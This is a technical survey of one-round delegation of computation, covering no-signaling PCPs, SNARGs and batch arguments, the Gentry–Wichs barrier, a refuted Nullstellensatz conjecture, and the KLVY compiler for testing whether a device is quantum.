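- The theorem in the 2013 paper limits a cheating prover of size $2^{O(\lambda)}$ to a success probability of $2^{-\lambda}$, for any $\lambda$ above a fixed power of $\log T$. The messages of the multi-prover proof are longer than $\lambda$ bits, so the attack may take more than $2^\lambda$ steps. Keys of polynomial length can withstand that only if the encryption is sub-exponentially secure.
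- The survey's definition covers only provers that run in polynomial time, and asks only that their chance of success be negligible. For a computation of polynomial length, a multi-prover proof with messages of polylogarithmic length is enough. Searching through all possible answers then takes quasi-polynomial time, so the weaker assumption is sufficient.

For a computation of polynomial length, sub-exponential security allows keys of length polylogarithmic in $n$. The weaker assumption of quasi-polynomial security requires longer keys, whose length grows as a power of $n$, although the client can make that power arbitrarily small.

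### What the scheme costs

Before 2013, the best one-round schemes based on comparable assumptions were for computations that parallelise well, and the client's work grew with the depth of the circuit. In the 2013 scheme, the client's work grows with memory instead. For a computation of $T$ steps that uses memory $S$, the client sends about $S\lambda$ encrypted questions, most of them dummies, and runs in time $(n + \mathrm{poly}(S,\lambda))\,\mathrm{polylog}(T)$. The scheme suits algorithms that repeat a loop many times in a small memory. Kalai and colleagues give the examples of linear programming and the perceptron algorithm, an early method for training a classifier. For a computation of polynomial length, the client's time is nearly linear in $n$ only if the memory is at most a small power of $n$.

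The augmented PCP removed the dependence on memory in 2014. For any deterministic computation of $T$ steps, the costs are now:

- one message from the client and one from the server, with a total length polynomial in $\lambda$ and $\log T$;
- time polynomial in $T$ and $\lambda$ for the honest server;
- time $n \cdot \mathrm{polylog}(T) + \mathrm{poly}(\lambda, \log T)$ for the client.

These formulas leave constants and exponents unspecified, so they don't predict real running times. The table below only illustrates orders of magnitude for an input of a million bits, with every constant set to 1, the overhead of encryption left out, and the polylogarithmic factor arbitrarily set to $(\log_2 T)^3$.

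| Steps $T$ | Client's steps, $n(\log_2 T)^3$ | Saving over redoing the computation | $(\log_2 T)^{10}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2^{40}$, about $10^{12}$ | $6 \times 10^{10}$ | 17 times | $10^{16}$ |
| $2^{60}$, about $10^{18}$ | $2 \times 10^{11}$ | 5 million times | $6 \times 10^{17}$ |
| $2^{80}$, about $10^{24}$ | $5 \times 10^{11}$ | 2 trillion times | $10^{19}$ |

The saving grows quickly as the computation gets longer because the client's work hardly changes. But the saving depends heavily on the exponent. With a fourth power instead of a third, the client would need more than $2^{40}$ steps to check a computation of $2^{40}$ steps.

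The last column shows how large the exponent can be. The construction's verifier reads whole lines of a field with about $(\log N)^{10}$ elements, where $N$ is at least about $T$. For a computation of $2^{40}$ steps, a line would have about 10,000 times as many points as the computation has steps. A line is shorter than the computation only beyond about $2^{59}$ steps.

The server's running time is also uncertain. For a computation of $2^{40}$ steps, proving would need about $2 \times 10^{13}$ steps if it took $T^{1.1}$, which is feasible, but about $10^{24}$ if it took $T^2$.

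### Reducing the assumption to ordinary security

*Non-Interactive RAM and Batch NP Delegation from any PIR* (Brakerski, Holmgren and Kalai, 2016) removed the need for unusually strong encryption by proving that essentially the same PCP is sound against computationally no-signaling provers. If a machine's answers violate this weaker condition, an attacker can detect the signal with an efficient test instead of the table of $2^\ell$ entries. The attack on the encryption then runs in polynomial time, so ordinary security rules it out.

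This made the PCP's own soundness harder to prove. The earlier analysis conditions the prover's answers on its passing a set of tests. If the prover passes only with tiny probability, there may be no efficient way to sample these conditioned answers. In that case, an efficient test that detected signaling in them would not lead to an efficient attack.

Brakerski and colleagues therefore produce the conditioned answers by trial and error. Suppose the prover passes with probability at least $\lambda^{-c}$ for some constant $c$. To get answers for a set $Q$ of places, they ask the prover about $Q$ together with a full set of the verifier's questions, and check whether it passes. They repeat this up to $\lambda^{c+1}$ times and keep the answers to $Q$ from the first success. If $\lambda = 100$ and the prover passes 1 percent of the time, the chance that all 10,000 attempts fail is about $2 \times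 10^{-44}$.

The procedure is efficient, so an efficient test that detected signaling in its output could be combined with it to detect signaling in the original prover's answers. The new prover also passes almost all of a fresh set of tests with probability close to 1, as the rest of the analysis requires. However, the procedure works only for provers that succeed reasonably often, so the analysis guarantees only that cheating succeeds with negligible probability, not with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$.

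Brakerski and colleagues had to remove the extra provers that computed values of $\hat\varphi$, the polynomial that describes the circuit's wiring, because the argument for combining those provers' proof with the main one does not apply to provers that are only computationally no-signaling. The verifier computes the values itself, which is possible because a computer program follows the same rules at every step.

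In their version, each variable has a step number $t$ and a position $w$ within that step. Every clause involves either three variables from one step, or two from one step and one from the next. The same clauses appear at every step, so two small functions $\psi_A$ and $\psi_B$ can describe them all. Apart from a few clauses for the start and end of the computation,

$$\hat\varphi = \delta(t_1,t_2,t_3)\,\hat\psi_A(w_1,w_2,w_3,b_1,b_2,b_3) + s(t_1,t_2,t_3)\,\hat\psi_B(w_1,w_2,w_3,b_1,b_2,b_3).$$

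On the grid, the polynomial $\delta$ is 1 if all three step numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. The polynomial $s$ is 1 if the first two are equal and the third is one higher. Adding 1 to a number raises one digit, resets all the later digits from their maximum to zero and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, as when binary 1011 becomes 1100. So $s$ is a sum of simple products, one for each possible position of the raised digit. The verifier can therefore compute any value of $\hat\varphi$ in time polynomial in the length of the program and $\lambda$, however many steps the program runs.

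With these changes, any private information retrieval scheme with ordinary security and short enough messages is sufficient. Such schemes exist if finding approximately shortest vectors in high-dimensional lattices is hard in the worst case.

### Statements chosen after the first message

The client's encrypted questions do not depend on the statement that the server will prove. But the 2014 scheme guarantees soundness only for statements that the server fixes before it sees the questions. The guarantee therefore does not cover the more convenient setup in which the client publishes the questions once, as a public key, and servers then choose what to prove.

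Write $pp$ for the client's first message and $st$ for the private information that it keeps. A scheme has adaptive soundness for a set $L$ of true statements if, for every efficient prover $P^*$,

$$\Pr\big[\,x \notin L \text{ and the client accepts } (x, \pi) \text{ using } st\,\big] \text{ is negligible, where } (x,\pi) = P^*(pp).$$

In the ordinary definition, the prover has to choose $x$ before the client generates $pp$ and $st$.

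A deliberately flawed scheme shows why it matters whether the prover chooses the statement before or after seeing the client's first message. Suppose that message includes a random string of $\lambda$ bits, and the client accepts any proof, valid or not, if the statement begins with that string. A false statement chosen beforehand begins with the string with probability only $2^{-\lambda}$, so the flaw does no harm. A prover who chooses the statement afterwards can always pick a false one that begins with the string.

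One way to get adaptive soundness is to make a scheme's ordinary soundness error far smaller than $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the length of the statement in bits. This works because a guess made in advance matches the statement the prover later chooses with probability $2^{-n}$. But the messages would then have to grow with $n$, the client would have to limit the length of statements in advance, and the encryption would again need sub-exponential security.

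Brakerski and colleagues instead include the statement $x$ in the no-signaling condition. Kalai describes $x$ as the answer to an extra dummy question. The joint distribution of $x$ and any group's answers must look the same to every efficient test, whatever questions the other provers receive. Encryption enforces this too, because the server sends $x$ unencrypted, so an attacker can include it in the test without a secret key.

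The soundness proof for a fixed statement still does not work when the prover chooses the statement. That proof relies on questioning the same cheating prover about many sets of places and comparing the answers with the one correct computation. If the prover chooses a new statement each time, there is no single computation to compare them with. Brakerski and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two claims that the prover makes at the same time. This method depends on how they represent a computer's memory.

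### Programs with random-access memory

Real programs read and write one memory location at a time. A binary search in a sorted list of a billion entries reads only about 30 of them, but a circuit for the same search takes all billion as inputs. In 2015, Kalai and Omer Paneth extended the 2014 scheme to programs with random-access memory, so that the server's work depends on the number of steps the program takes rather than the size of its memory.

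They use a hash tree, a standard way to summarise a large file. A hash function compresses $2\lambda$ bits to $\lambda$ bits. One divides the memory into blocks, hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until a single $\lambda$-bit value remains, called the digest. One can show that a block belongs to the memory by giving the neighbouring hash at each level, about 30 hashes for a billion blocks. After writing to a block, a program can update the digest by recomputing only the hashes between that block and the digest.

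The client computes the digest once and can then discard the memory. The proof covers only the program's small working state, its output and the current digest at each step. When the program finishes, the server returns the output, the new digest and a proof that both are correct. The client can use the new digest to check the next program.

Many different files have the same digest, so a digest doesn't determine the memory. But a collision-resistant hash function makes it infeasible to find two files with the same digest. This needs no new assumption, since one can construct such a function from the retrieval scheme.

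Soundness now means that no efficient prover can produce a program $M$, a digest $d$ and accepted proofs of two different results for the same number of steps. If $d$ is the digest of some memory, this rules out accepted proofs of false results, because a prover could pair such a proof with the honest proof of the true result and so break soundness. Even if an efficient prover invents a digest that belongs to no memory, it cannot produce accepted proofs of two different results.

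To prove it, Brakerski and colleagues look for the step at which the two claimed runs first separate. Let $D_i$ be the probability that both runs have the same working state, output and digest after $i$ steps. The runs start from the same digest and end with different results, so $D_0$ is close to 1 and $D_T$ is close to 0. For every $i$,

$$D_i - D_{i+1} \le \Pr[\text{the runs agree after step } i \text{ and differ after step } i+1].$$

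The left sides add up to about 1 over the $T$ steps, so for some $i$ the probability on the right is at least about $1/T$. If the program takes 1,000 steps, there is one particular step where the two runs agree before it and differ after it in at least about 1 in 1,000 trials. When this happens, both runs have followed the same program from the same state and digest but reached different results. That is possible only if they used different memory contents with the same digest, which is a collision in the hash function.

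$D_i$ is meaningful because the no-signaling condition makes the probability of agreement after step $i$ essentially the same whether step $i$ is read with step $i-1$ or step $i+1$. The argument uses only whether the two runs agree, so it still works even though the prover may choose a different program and digest in every trial. If $T$ is larger than any polynomial in $\lambda$, a probability of $1/T$ is too small to find a collision efficiently, so the guarantee for such long computations requires even stronger assumptions.

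The guarantee only covers two runs of the same program, which leaves a loophole when the prover invents a digest. Let $f$ be a program and let $g$ always output one more than $f$. The definition does not stop a prover from producing accepted proofs that both programs output 0 on the same invented digest. Brakerski and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The one-round schemes described so far compare as follows:

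| Scheme | Computations covered | Client's cost grows with | Server chooses the statement | Encryption must withstand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kalai and Raz with Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs, 2009 | parallel computations of depth $D$ | $D$ | before the first message | super-polynomial attacks |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2013 | $T$ steps with memory $S$ | $S$ and $\log T$ | before | super-polynomial attacks |
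| Kalai and colleagues, 2014 | any $T$ steps | $\log T$ | before | super-polynomial attacks |
| Kalai and Paneth, 2015 | any $T$ steps with random-access memory | $\log T$ | before | super-polynomial attacks |
| Dwork and colleagues, 2016 | NC | $D$ | before | polynomial attacks |
| Brakerski and colleagues, 2016 | any $T$ steps with random-access memory | $\log T$ | before or after | polynomial attacks |

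### Who can check the proof

In all of these schemes, only the client can check a proof. The server replies with a list of ciphertexts, and the verifier's tests apply to the answers encrypted in them. The client keeps the original questions and the secret keys that decrypt the answers.

Publishing the keys would let anyone check old proofs, but it would also reveal the questions. A server that knows every question can make up answers that pass, just as a single prover who sees both questions can always win the triangle game. So a client who wants to convince someone else that a result is correct must either be trusted or share the keys with that person, who could then forge proofs.

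A server may also learn from whether the client accepts. Suppose it wants to know the first bit of one encrypted question. It prepares an honest proof of a true statement, except that, working under the encryption, it answers that question correctly if the bit is 0 and incorrectly if the bit is 1. If the question belongs to a low-degree test, a single wrong value on the line makes the test fail, so the client accepts if the bit is 0 and rejects if it is 1.

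The server can repeat this for every bit, sending only true statements, until it has learned all the questions. If the questions have 10,000 bits in total, this takes at most 10,000 verdicts, and the server can then prove any false statement.

Brakerski and colleagues therefore guarantee soundness only if the server never learns whether the client accepted a dishonest proof, or if the client generates new keys whenever the server does learn this. In 2016 they knew of no scheme based on standard assumptions that offered any security against a server that sees the verdicts. Keeping the verdicts secret may be difficult, since a client who repeats a job or withholds payment reveals that it rejected the proof.

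Changing the keys after every rejection works if the scheme is adaptively sound. Every verdict before the first rejection is an acceptance, so a server could assume these verdicts without seeing them. If it sends $m$ proofs under one set of keys, seeing the verdicts can therefore raise its chance of passing off a false statement to at most $m$ times the original negligible bound. But a malicious server can force the client to publish new keys as often as it likes by sending invalid proofs.

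## Can the method give public checking and cover statements that need a witness?

In the 2014 scheme, only the client who holds the secret keys can check a proof. The computation must also be deterministic, so a server cannot use the scheme to show that a hidden solution exists. By 2021, researchers had built schemes whose proofs anyone can check, under a standard assumption. They have removed the restriction to deterministic computation only for some problems, and a recent attempt to cover all of NP rested on a conjecture that turned out to be false.

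### Checking without a secret key

For a proof to be publicly checkable, anyone must be able to tell, without decrypting, whether the server's encrypted answers pass the verifier's tests. The tests are polynomial equations, so recognising encryptions of zero would be enough. But a procedure that recognised every encryption of zero would break the encryption. Given a ciphertext of an unknown number $s$, anyone could subtract one guess after another under encryption until the procedure detected a zero, which would reveal $s$.

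In 2017, Omer Paneth and Guy Rothblum proposed encryption with a weaker zero test. The test accepts a zero that comes from a formula equal to zero for every possible secret, such as $s \cdot s - s^2$, and it never accepts an encryption of a nonzero number. An honest server passes because its answers satisfy the equations for every choice of questions. If a cheating server passes, its answers must satisfy the equations, so the soundness of the no-signaling proof still applies. However, Paneth and Rothblum could build such encryption only from multilinear maps, whose security was in doubt.

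In 2019, Kalai, Paneth and Lisa Yang replaced multilinear maps with bilinear maps, which cryptographers had used safely for years. A bilinear map lets anyone multiply two hidden numbers once. According to *PCP and Delegating Computation* (2019), earlier publicly checkable schemes for all polynomial-time computations needed non-standard assumptions. The new scheme's assumption was at least falsifiable, which means an efficient referee can check whether an attacker has broken it. In the first version of the scheme, the public string was as long as the computation. Kalai, Paneth and Yang then shortened it by using the scheme to prove statements about its own proofs.

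### Proving many statements at once

In 2021, Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin reached the same goal assuming only that learning with errors is hard for polynomial-time attackers. Their scheme is a succinct non-interactive argument (SNARG), in which someone publishes a reference string once and a server can then convince anyone by sending a single short proof. For a computation of $T$ steps, the lengths of the proof and reference string and the checking time are all polylogarithmic in $T$, apart from the time to read the input and factors that depend on the security parameter.

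Their main tool is a batch argument, which proves $k$ NP statements with a proof about as long as one statement would need. For example, a server could prove that each of a million transactions has a valid signature without sending a million signatures. Batch arguments don't give short proofs for NP, because a batch of one statement saves nothing. But a long deterministic computation is a batch of small statements, one for each step.

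To link the steps, the server must commit to the whole list of the program's states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, each consisting of a small working state and a digest of the memory. It does so with a special hash function. Whoever creates the hash key chooses one position in the list, and the key hides this choice. The list's digest completely fixes the entry at that position, and a secret trapdoor recovers it. In the simplest version of the hash function, the key is an encrypted PIR query and the digest is the reply. The server can also open any single entry without sending the rest of the list.

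The public string contains two such keys. The server hashes its list under both, then gives a batch argument with one statement for each step. The statement is that the server can open the entries before and after the step, that both digests agree on them, and that the program leads from one to the other. The batch argument's key also hides the number of one statement, and the server cannot feasibly cheat on that statement.

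The trapdoors appear only in the soundness proof. For a program of three steps, it moves the hidden positions as follows:

| Stage | Position hidden in the first key | Position hidden in the second key | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $s_0$ is the known starting state, so $s_1$ is right |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | $s_1$ is still right, so $s_2$ is right |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | $s_2$ is still right, so $s_3$ is right |

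The word "still" depends on a no-signaling condition. Only the first key changes between the first two stages, and the second key's trapdoor recovers $s_1$. Suppose $s_1$ is right 99 percent of the time in stage 1 and 90 percent of the time in stage 2. Someone without the first trapdoor could then run the server, recover $s_1$ with the second trapdoor, compare it with the true state and learn something about the position hidden in the first key. A secure key rules this out. The value the server commits to at one hidden position therefore cannot depend detectably on the other hidden position, just as one prover's answer could not depend on another's question.

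Each step adds a negligible error, so the total error stays negligible over any polynomial number of steps. The induction is simpler than the one for the 2014 PCP because the batch argument makes each step almost always correct, whereas the PCP's tests left a larger error at every gate.

To build the batch argument, Choudhuri, Jain and Jin have the server write an ordinary PCP for each statement in a separate row and hash every column, using keys that hide the choice of one row. The checker needs to read the same few columns in every row, and the server chooses them for the checker by hashing its own digests, a method known as the Fiat–Shamir transformation. This is risky in general, because a server might search for digests that lead to columns where a false statement passes. Here the digests already fix the contents of the hidden row. If that row's statement is false, only a small fraction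 of the possible choices would let it pass, and the learning with errors assumption provides hash functions for which the server can't feasibly find digests that hash to one of them. The openings of the chosen columns would be too long to send, so the server uses a smaller batch argument to prove that they pass, and the procedure repeats.

Public checking also stops the attack in which a server uses the client's verdicts to learn the client's questions. The server can run the check itself, so it learns nothing new from a verdict.

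### Why NP needs long messages

The linear program that confines no-signaling provers to EXP makes statements that need a witness harder to cover, and it also limits how short the provers' messages can be. For a PCP with $\ell$ places and locality $K$, the program has roughly $\ell^K$ variables, one for each set of places and each list of answers. For a formula with a million variables, a PCP of about $2^{60}$ places and a locality of 400, the program has about $2^{24{,}000}$ variables. Solving it would take far less time than trying all $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ assignments to the formula.

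Most researchers doubt that any algorithm can do this for every formula. If deciding the satisfiability of formulas with $n$ variables requires time exponential in $n$, then a no-signaling PCP for NP cannot have both polynomial length and a locality much smaller than $n$. Its questions and answers would then need at least about $n$ bits in total, as many as the witness.

### Witnesses that a small memory can process

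The bound allows nondeterministic computations that use little memory. Suppose a server claims that some of the numbers 3, 5 and 6 add up to 10. A program can read the witness one choice at a time and store only the running total. The possible totals are 0 and 3 after the first choice, 0, 3, 5 and 8 after the second, and 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14 after the third. Since 10 is not among the final totals, the claim is false.

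The input determines which running totals are reachable, though not the total itself, because the witness may vary. This gives the soundness proof the fixed reference that it lacks for general NP statements. If one total is reachable and the next step follows the program, the next total is reachable too, so a server that claims an unreachable total, such as 10, must break the rule at some step. The proof can therefore add up the errors from step to step, as it does for a deterministic computation.

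In 2018, Badrinarayanan, Kalai, Khurana, Sahai and Wichs gave a two-message scheme for all computations of this kind. For a computation with $T$ steps and memory $S$, the messages have length polynomial in $S$, the client runs in time $n \cdot \mathrm{polylog}(T) + \mathrm{poly}(S)$, and the honest server runs in time polynomial in $T$. The server may choose the statement after seeing the client's first message. The encryption must be sub-exponentially secure. This fits the argument above, because deciding whether a state is reachable can take about $2^S$ steps.

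The scheme saves communication only when the memory is much smaller than the witness. For colouring a general graph, a program that reads the colours in order has to remember most of them, so sending the colouring itself would take no more communication. Only the key holder can check the scheme's proofs, but in 2021 Kalai, Vaikuntanathan and Zhang used batch arguments to make proofs for low-memory computations publicly checkable, assuming that learning with errors is sub-exponentially hard.

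A short proof of falsity can play the same role as the list of reachable totals. In the propositional-logic scheme of Jin and colleagues, the soundness proof follows a logical refutation of the false statement line by line. The server does not need to know the refutation, and the length of the server's proof grows only polylogarithmically with the refutation's length. The reference string grows with the space needed to check the refutation. The guarantee does not cover false statements that have no short refutation.

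### The barrier of Gentry and Wichs

In 2011, Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs found a separate obstacle that applies whether or not a scheme uses no-signaling proofs. It concerns SNARGs for NP with adaptive soundness, where the server chooses the statement after seeing the reference string. Cryptographers usually prove soundness with a black-box reduction, an efficient algorithm that runs any cheating server, looks only at its outputs and uses them to break an assumption. Gentry and Wichs showed that no such reduction can base an adaptively sound SNARG for NP on a falsifiable assumption, unless the assumption is already false. Their argument needs NP statements whose truth is very hard to determine:

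1. Imagine a server with unlimited computing power that picks a false statement and attaches a short string that makes the pair look like a true statement with an honest proof. A suitable string must exist. Otherwise one could distinguish false statements from true ones by searching all strings of that length.
2. This server breaks soundness, so the reduction can use it to break the assumption.
3. Replace the server with an ordinary program that generates a true statement along with its witness and proves it honestly. The reduction cannot tell the difference, so it still breaks the assumption.
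4. The reduction and the program are both efficient, so the assumption was false from the start.

The third step fails if the false statement is fixed in advance, because there is then no true statement to put in its place. For that case, Chen and Jin (2026), in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, rule out certain black-box reductions when the reference string is shorter than the witness, assuming that a strong kind of pseudorandom generator exists. Their result covers only reductions whose questions to the server are all fixed in advance and don't grow in number with the statement. But they observe that every known SNARG based on the polynomial hardness of a standard assumption has a reduction that runs the server only once.

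Some schemes avoid the 2011 barrier by relying on idealised hash functions or on assumptions that aren't falsifiable. In 2024, Brent Waters and David Wu also avoided it by building an adaptively sound SNARG for NP from obfuscation, with a reduction that takes time exponential in the length of the witness. Cryptographers would most like a SNARG for NP from an assumption as standard as learning with errors, but none of these methods gives one.

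### A PCP too long to write down

In *SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited*, Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) returned to no-signaling PCPs to look for a way to build SNARGs for NP. They noticed that the linear program is not an obstacle if the PCP is exponentially long, because the program is then exponentially large too and offers no apparent way to solve NP problems too quickly.

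A server cannot write down such a PCP, but it doesn't need to if it can compute any single entry from the witness. The XOR-based PCP that Chiesa and colleagues studied allows this. Devadas and colleagues apply a simplified version to systems of equations over bits. The witness consists of bits $w_1, \dots, w_n$. The server adds a bit $w_{ij} = w_i w_j$ for every pair, for a total of $N = n + n(n-1)/2$ bits. Each equation sets the XOR of three of these $N$ bits to a given value. The PCP lists the XOR of every subset of the $N$ bits. With $n = 1{,}000$, it has $2^{500{,}500}$ entries, and a question takes 500,500 bits to write, but the answer is a single bit.

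The long questions go into the reusable reference string, while the server's proof stays short. Chen and Jin's result does not apply to such a scheme because it covers only reference strings shorter than the witness.

The verifier makes the same kinds of check as in the 11-bit test, but it checks each product rule $w_{ij} = w_i w_j$ and each equation separately instead of combining them at random. Devadas and colleagues don't need these checks to catch a cheating prover on average. Mathialagan, Devadas and colleagues, in *SNARGs for NP & Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited*, the slides for the same work, define a much weaker property. For every false statement and every no-signaling strategy, there must be at least one set of questions $Q$ with

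$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts the answers to } Q] \le 1 - \frac{1}{\mathrm{poly}(n)}.$$

A verifier that picked its questions at random might never hit that set.

This weak soundness is still useful because of a construction in *Universal SNARGs for NP from Proofs of Correctness* (Jin, Kalai and colleagues, 2024). The server computes on encrypted data, hashes all the intermediate values and adds a batch argument that each step was done correctly. The paper proves that this construction is sound if any SNARG of suitable length exists whose completeness has a short proof in Extended Frege, a standard system of propositional logic. The construction also provides public checking, even if only a key holder can check proofs from that SNARG.

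Devadas and colleagues showed that a version of this construction works even when the underlying PCP has only weak soundness. The batch argument makes the server's encrypted answers consistent, in every small group of steps, with an honest computation from a valid witness, and honest answers pass every test. Because the encryption hides the questions, the server cannot pass on some sets of questions and fail on others without revealing something about those sets. A cheating server would therefore have to pass on every set $Q$ with probability close to 1, which weak soundness rules out.

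Weak soundness guarantees that some set exposes a cheating server, but the set depends on the server, and the guarantee gives no way to find it by running the server. Because the soundness proof makes non-black-box use of the server, Devadas and colleagues describe it as a blueprint to which Gentry and Wichs's 2011 barrier does not apply. That barrier concerns adaptive soundness, and this scheme is only non-adaptively sound, so the blueprint matters more for future schemes.

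The cryptography is ordinary by comparison and can rest on learning with errors or on standard assumptions about bilinear maps or discrete logarithms. Every answer is an XOR of bits that the server knows, so the encryption only has to support addition.

### The conjecture about polynomials

Mathialagan and colleagues prove without any conjecture that every no-signaling strategy has some chance of failing at least one test when the statement is false. Weak soundness requires more, because that chance might be too small to notice. Devadas and colleagues needed a conjecture about polynomials with real coefficients to rule this out.

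Replace each bit by a sign, so that $x_i = (-1)^{w_i}$ and $x_{ij} = (-1)^{w_{ij}}$. An XOR of bits becomes a product of signs, and each entry of the PCP therefore corresponds to one product of variables. The rule $w_{ij} = w_i w_j$ becomes $p_{ij} = 0$, where

$$p_{ij} = x_{ij} - \tfrac12(1 + x_i + x_j - x_i x_j).$$

For a polynomial $f$, let $\|f\|_1$ be the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients after replacing every $x^2$ by 1. The conjecture, known as the Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis, concerns polynomials that are zero whenever all the $p_{ij}$ are zero. It says that one can write each of them as

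$$f = \sum_{i<j} p_{ij}\, q_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i<j} \|q_{ij}\|_1 \le \mathrm{poly}(n)\cdot\|f\|_1.$$

Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, a classical theorem of algebra, guarantees that polynomials $q_{ij}$ exist. The conjecture adds that their coefficients need not be large.

For example, suppose the server claims that $w_{12} = 1$ and $w_1 = 0$. This is impossible, since a product can be 1 only if both factors are. In signs, the claims are $x_{12} = -1$ and $x_1 = 1$, and the polynomial

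$$f = \tfrac14(1 + x_1)(1 - x_{12})$$

equals 1 when both hold and 0 otherwise. It is therefore 0 whenever $w_{12} = w_1 w_2$. Here $\|f\|_1 = 1$, and $f = p_{12} \cdot (-\tfrac12 f)$, so the total cost is only 1/2.

The size of the coefficients matters because it determines how small errors add up. Suppose a strategy passes every set of tests with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. For each product of variables, let $E$ be the probability that the strategy answers 0 at the corresponding entry minus the probability that it answers 1, and extend $E$ to sums in the usual way. For a false statement with $m$ equations, average the products for all $2^m$ possible XORs of the equations, with signs chosen so that each term is 1 when its XOR holds. Call the result $f$. Then:

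- $E[f]$ is close to 1. The strategy nearly always satisfies each equation, so each XOR of equations fails with probability of order at most $m\varepsilon$.
- $f$ is 0 on every honest encoding. Each possible witness violates at least one equation, so exactly half of the XORs fail and the terms cancel.
- Multiplying $p_{ij}$ by one product of variables gives an expression that involves only a few PCP entries. The strategy nearly always obeys the product rule on them, so $E$ of this expression has size at most a constant times $\varepsilon$.

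If the conjecture holds, $|E[f]|$ is at most $\varepsilon$ times a polynomial in $n$. Since $|E[f]|$ is also close to 1, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $1/\mathrm{poly}(n)$, and the PCP has weak soundness. If $\varepsilon = 0$, the contradiction follows however large the coefficients are, so the result about perfect strategies needs no conjecture.

### Two refutations in one week

Devadas and colleagues posted their paper in January 2026. On 28 May, Jin (2026), in *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False*, gave a counterexample for exactly the product rules above, in which the total cost grows exponentially. Jin credits ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with the core idea of the proof, which he checked and reorganised. Three days later, Lombardi (2026), who had co-proposed the conjecture, described several families of polynomials for which it fails in *Counterexamples to the Low-Norm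 Nullstellensatz Hypothesis*. In each family there is an $f$ with $\|f\|_1 = 1$ for which every choice of the $q_{ij}$, or their equivalents, has total cost $2^{\Omega(n)}$. Some of his examples also refute generalisations of the conjecture that would have been enough for the scheme, so small changes to the conjecture are unlikely to save it.

Lombardi singles out polynomials that equal 1 on every input satisfying a given set of linear equations and 0 on all other inputs. The $f$ in the soundness argument has this form, so the counterexamples are relevant to it. With exponential coefficients, the argument shows only that a cheating strategy fails with some exponentially small probability, which is not enough for weak soundness.

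The refutations remove the scheme's security proof, but a false conjecture doesn't by itself give a server a way to cheat. To cheat, the server needs answers that follow a probability distribution on every small set of entries, with no negative probabilities. The argument above barely uses this nonnegativity. A different argument might use it to establish weak soundness for this PCP or another, but nobody has found such an argument yet.

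In *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems*, Hsieh, Jain and colleagues (2026) aim to cover all of NP without this conjecture. They start from the propositional-logic scheme, whose guarantee covers false statements with short refutations. If a server could get a proof of any other false statement accepted, that proof would be evidence that the statement has no short refutation in Extended Frege. They assume that a certain weak system of arithmetic cannot prove the correctness of any method for certifying that a statement has no such refutation. They show that this system can carry out the scheme's security proof, so successful cheating would contradict the assumption. They also need standard cryptographic assumptions and the widely believed claim that randomness doesn't make efficient algorithms fundamentally more powerful.

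Guan and Yogev (2025), in *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, revisit a construction by Silvio Micali in which the server commits to an ordinary PCP and derives the questions by hashing its commitment. With some commitment schemes, this construction is unsound for every hash function. Without using no-signaling proofs, Guan and Yogev prove a version sound under the learning with errors assumption, provided that a stronger type of commitment is available.

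## Can encryption force one machine to behave like truly separate provers?

A machine that receives all its encrypted questions at once can sometimes coordinate its answers like a Popescu–Rohrlich box. A verifier can prevent this by waiting for each answer before it sends the next question. A classical machine then does essentially no better than local provers, while a quantum machine can do as well as entangled provers, and recent theorems show that it can hardly do better.

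*Quantum Advantage from Any Non-Local Game* (Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues, 2022) proposed this method, known as the KLVY compiler after its four inventors' initials. The aim was to let an ordinary computer check that a remote device is quantum. The CHSH game does this for two devices that cannot communicate, but it is hard to be sure that the devices are not communicating.

### One question at a time

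For a game with two provers, the protocol has four messages:

1. The verifier draws the questions $x$ and $y$, encrypts $x$ and sends the ciphertext.
2. The machine returns a ciphertext, which should contain the first prover's answer $a$.
3. The verifier sends $y$ unencrypted.
4. The machine sends the second answer $b$, also unencrypted.

The verifier decrypts $a$ and applies the rule of the original game.

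An honest quantum machine plays both provers. For CHSH, it prepares two entangled particles and makes the first prover's measurement on one of them under encryption. When $y$ arrives, it measures the other without encryption. The encryption scheme must therefore allow quantum computations on encrypted data and preserve the entanglement with the unencrypted particle. Two schemes published in 2018, one by Urmila Mahadev and one by Zvika Brakerski, do both. The honest machine wins with probability about 0.854, as entangled provers do.

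The order of the messages matters because if $y$ arrived with the encrypted $x$, the machine could compute $x \wedge y$ under encryption as its first answer, reply 0 to $y$, and always win. In the real protocol, it has already fixed $a$ when it learns $y$. It can still compute a winning $b$ from $x$, $a$ and $y$ under encryption, but only as a ciphertext, and it must send $b$ in the clear. As *A computational test of quantum contextuality, and even simpler proofs of quantumness* (2024) explains, the verifier tests the correlation between an encrypted answer and an unencrypted one.

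### Rewinding a classical machine

After a classical machine sends its first answer, its memory is a string of bits that can be copied. One could ask it $y=0$, record the answer $b_0$, restore the memory from the copy, and ask $y=1$ to get $b_1$. Cryptographers call this rewinding. The verifier never does this, but for the soundness proof it is enough that it could be done, since that shows the machine's second answers come from a fixed table, like those of a local prover in a separate room.

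In the CHSH game, the answers must agree unless both questions are 1. If $x=0$, the first answer $a$ has to match both $b_0$ and $b_1$, so the machine can win for both values of $y$ only if the two entries are equal. If $x=1$, it can do so only if they differ. Otherwise it wins for exactly one value of $y$, whatever $a$ is. Let $e_x$ be the probability that the entries are equal when the ciphertext contains $x$. Then

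$$\Pr[\text{win}] \le \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac{e_0}{2}\Big) + \tfrac12\Big(1 - \tfrac{e_1}{2}\Big) = \tfrac34 + \tfrac{e_0 - e_1}{4}.$$

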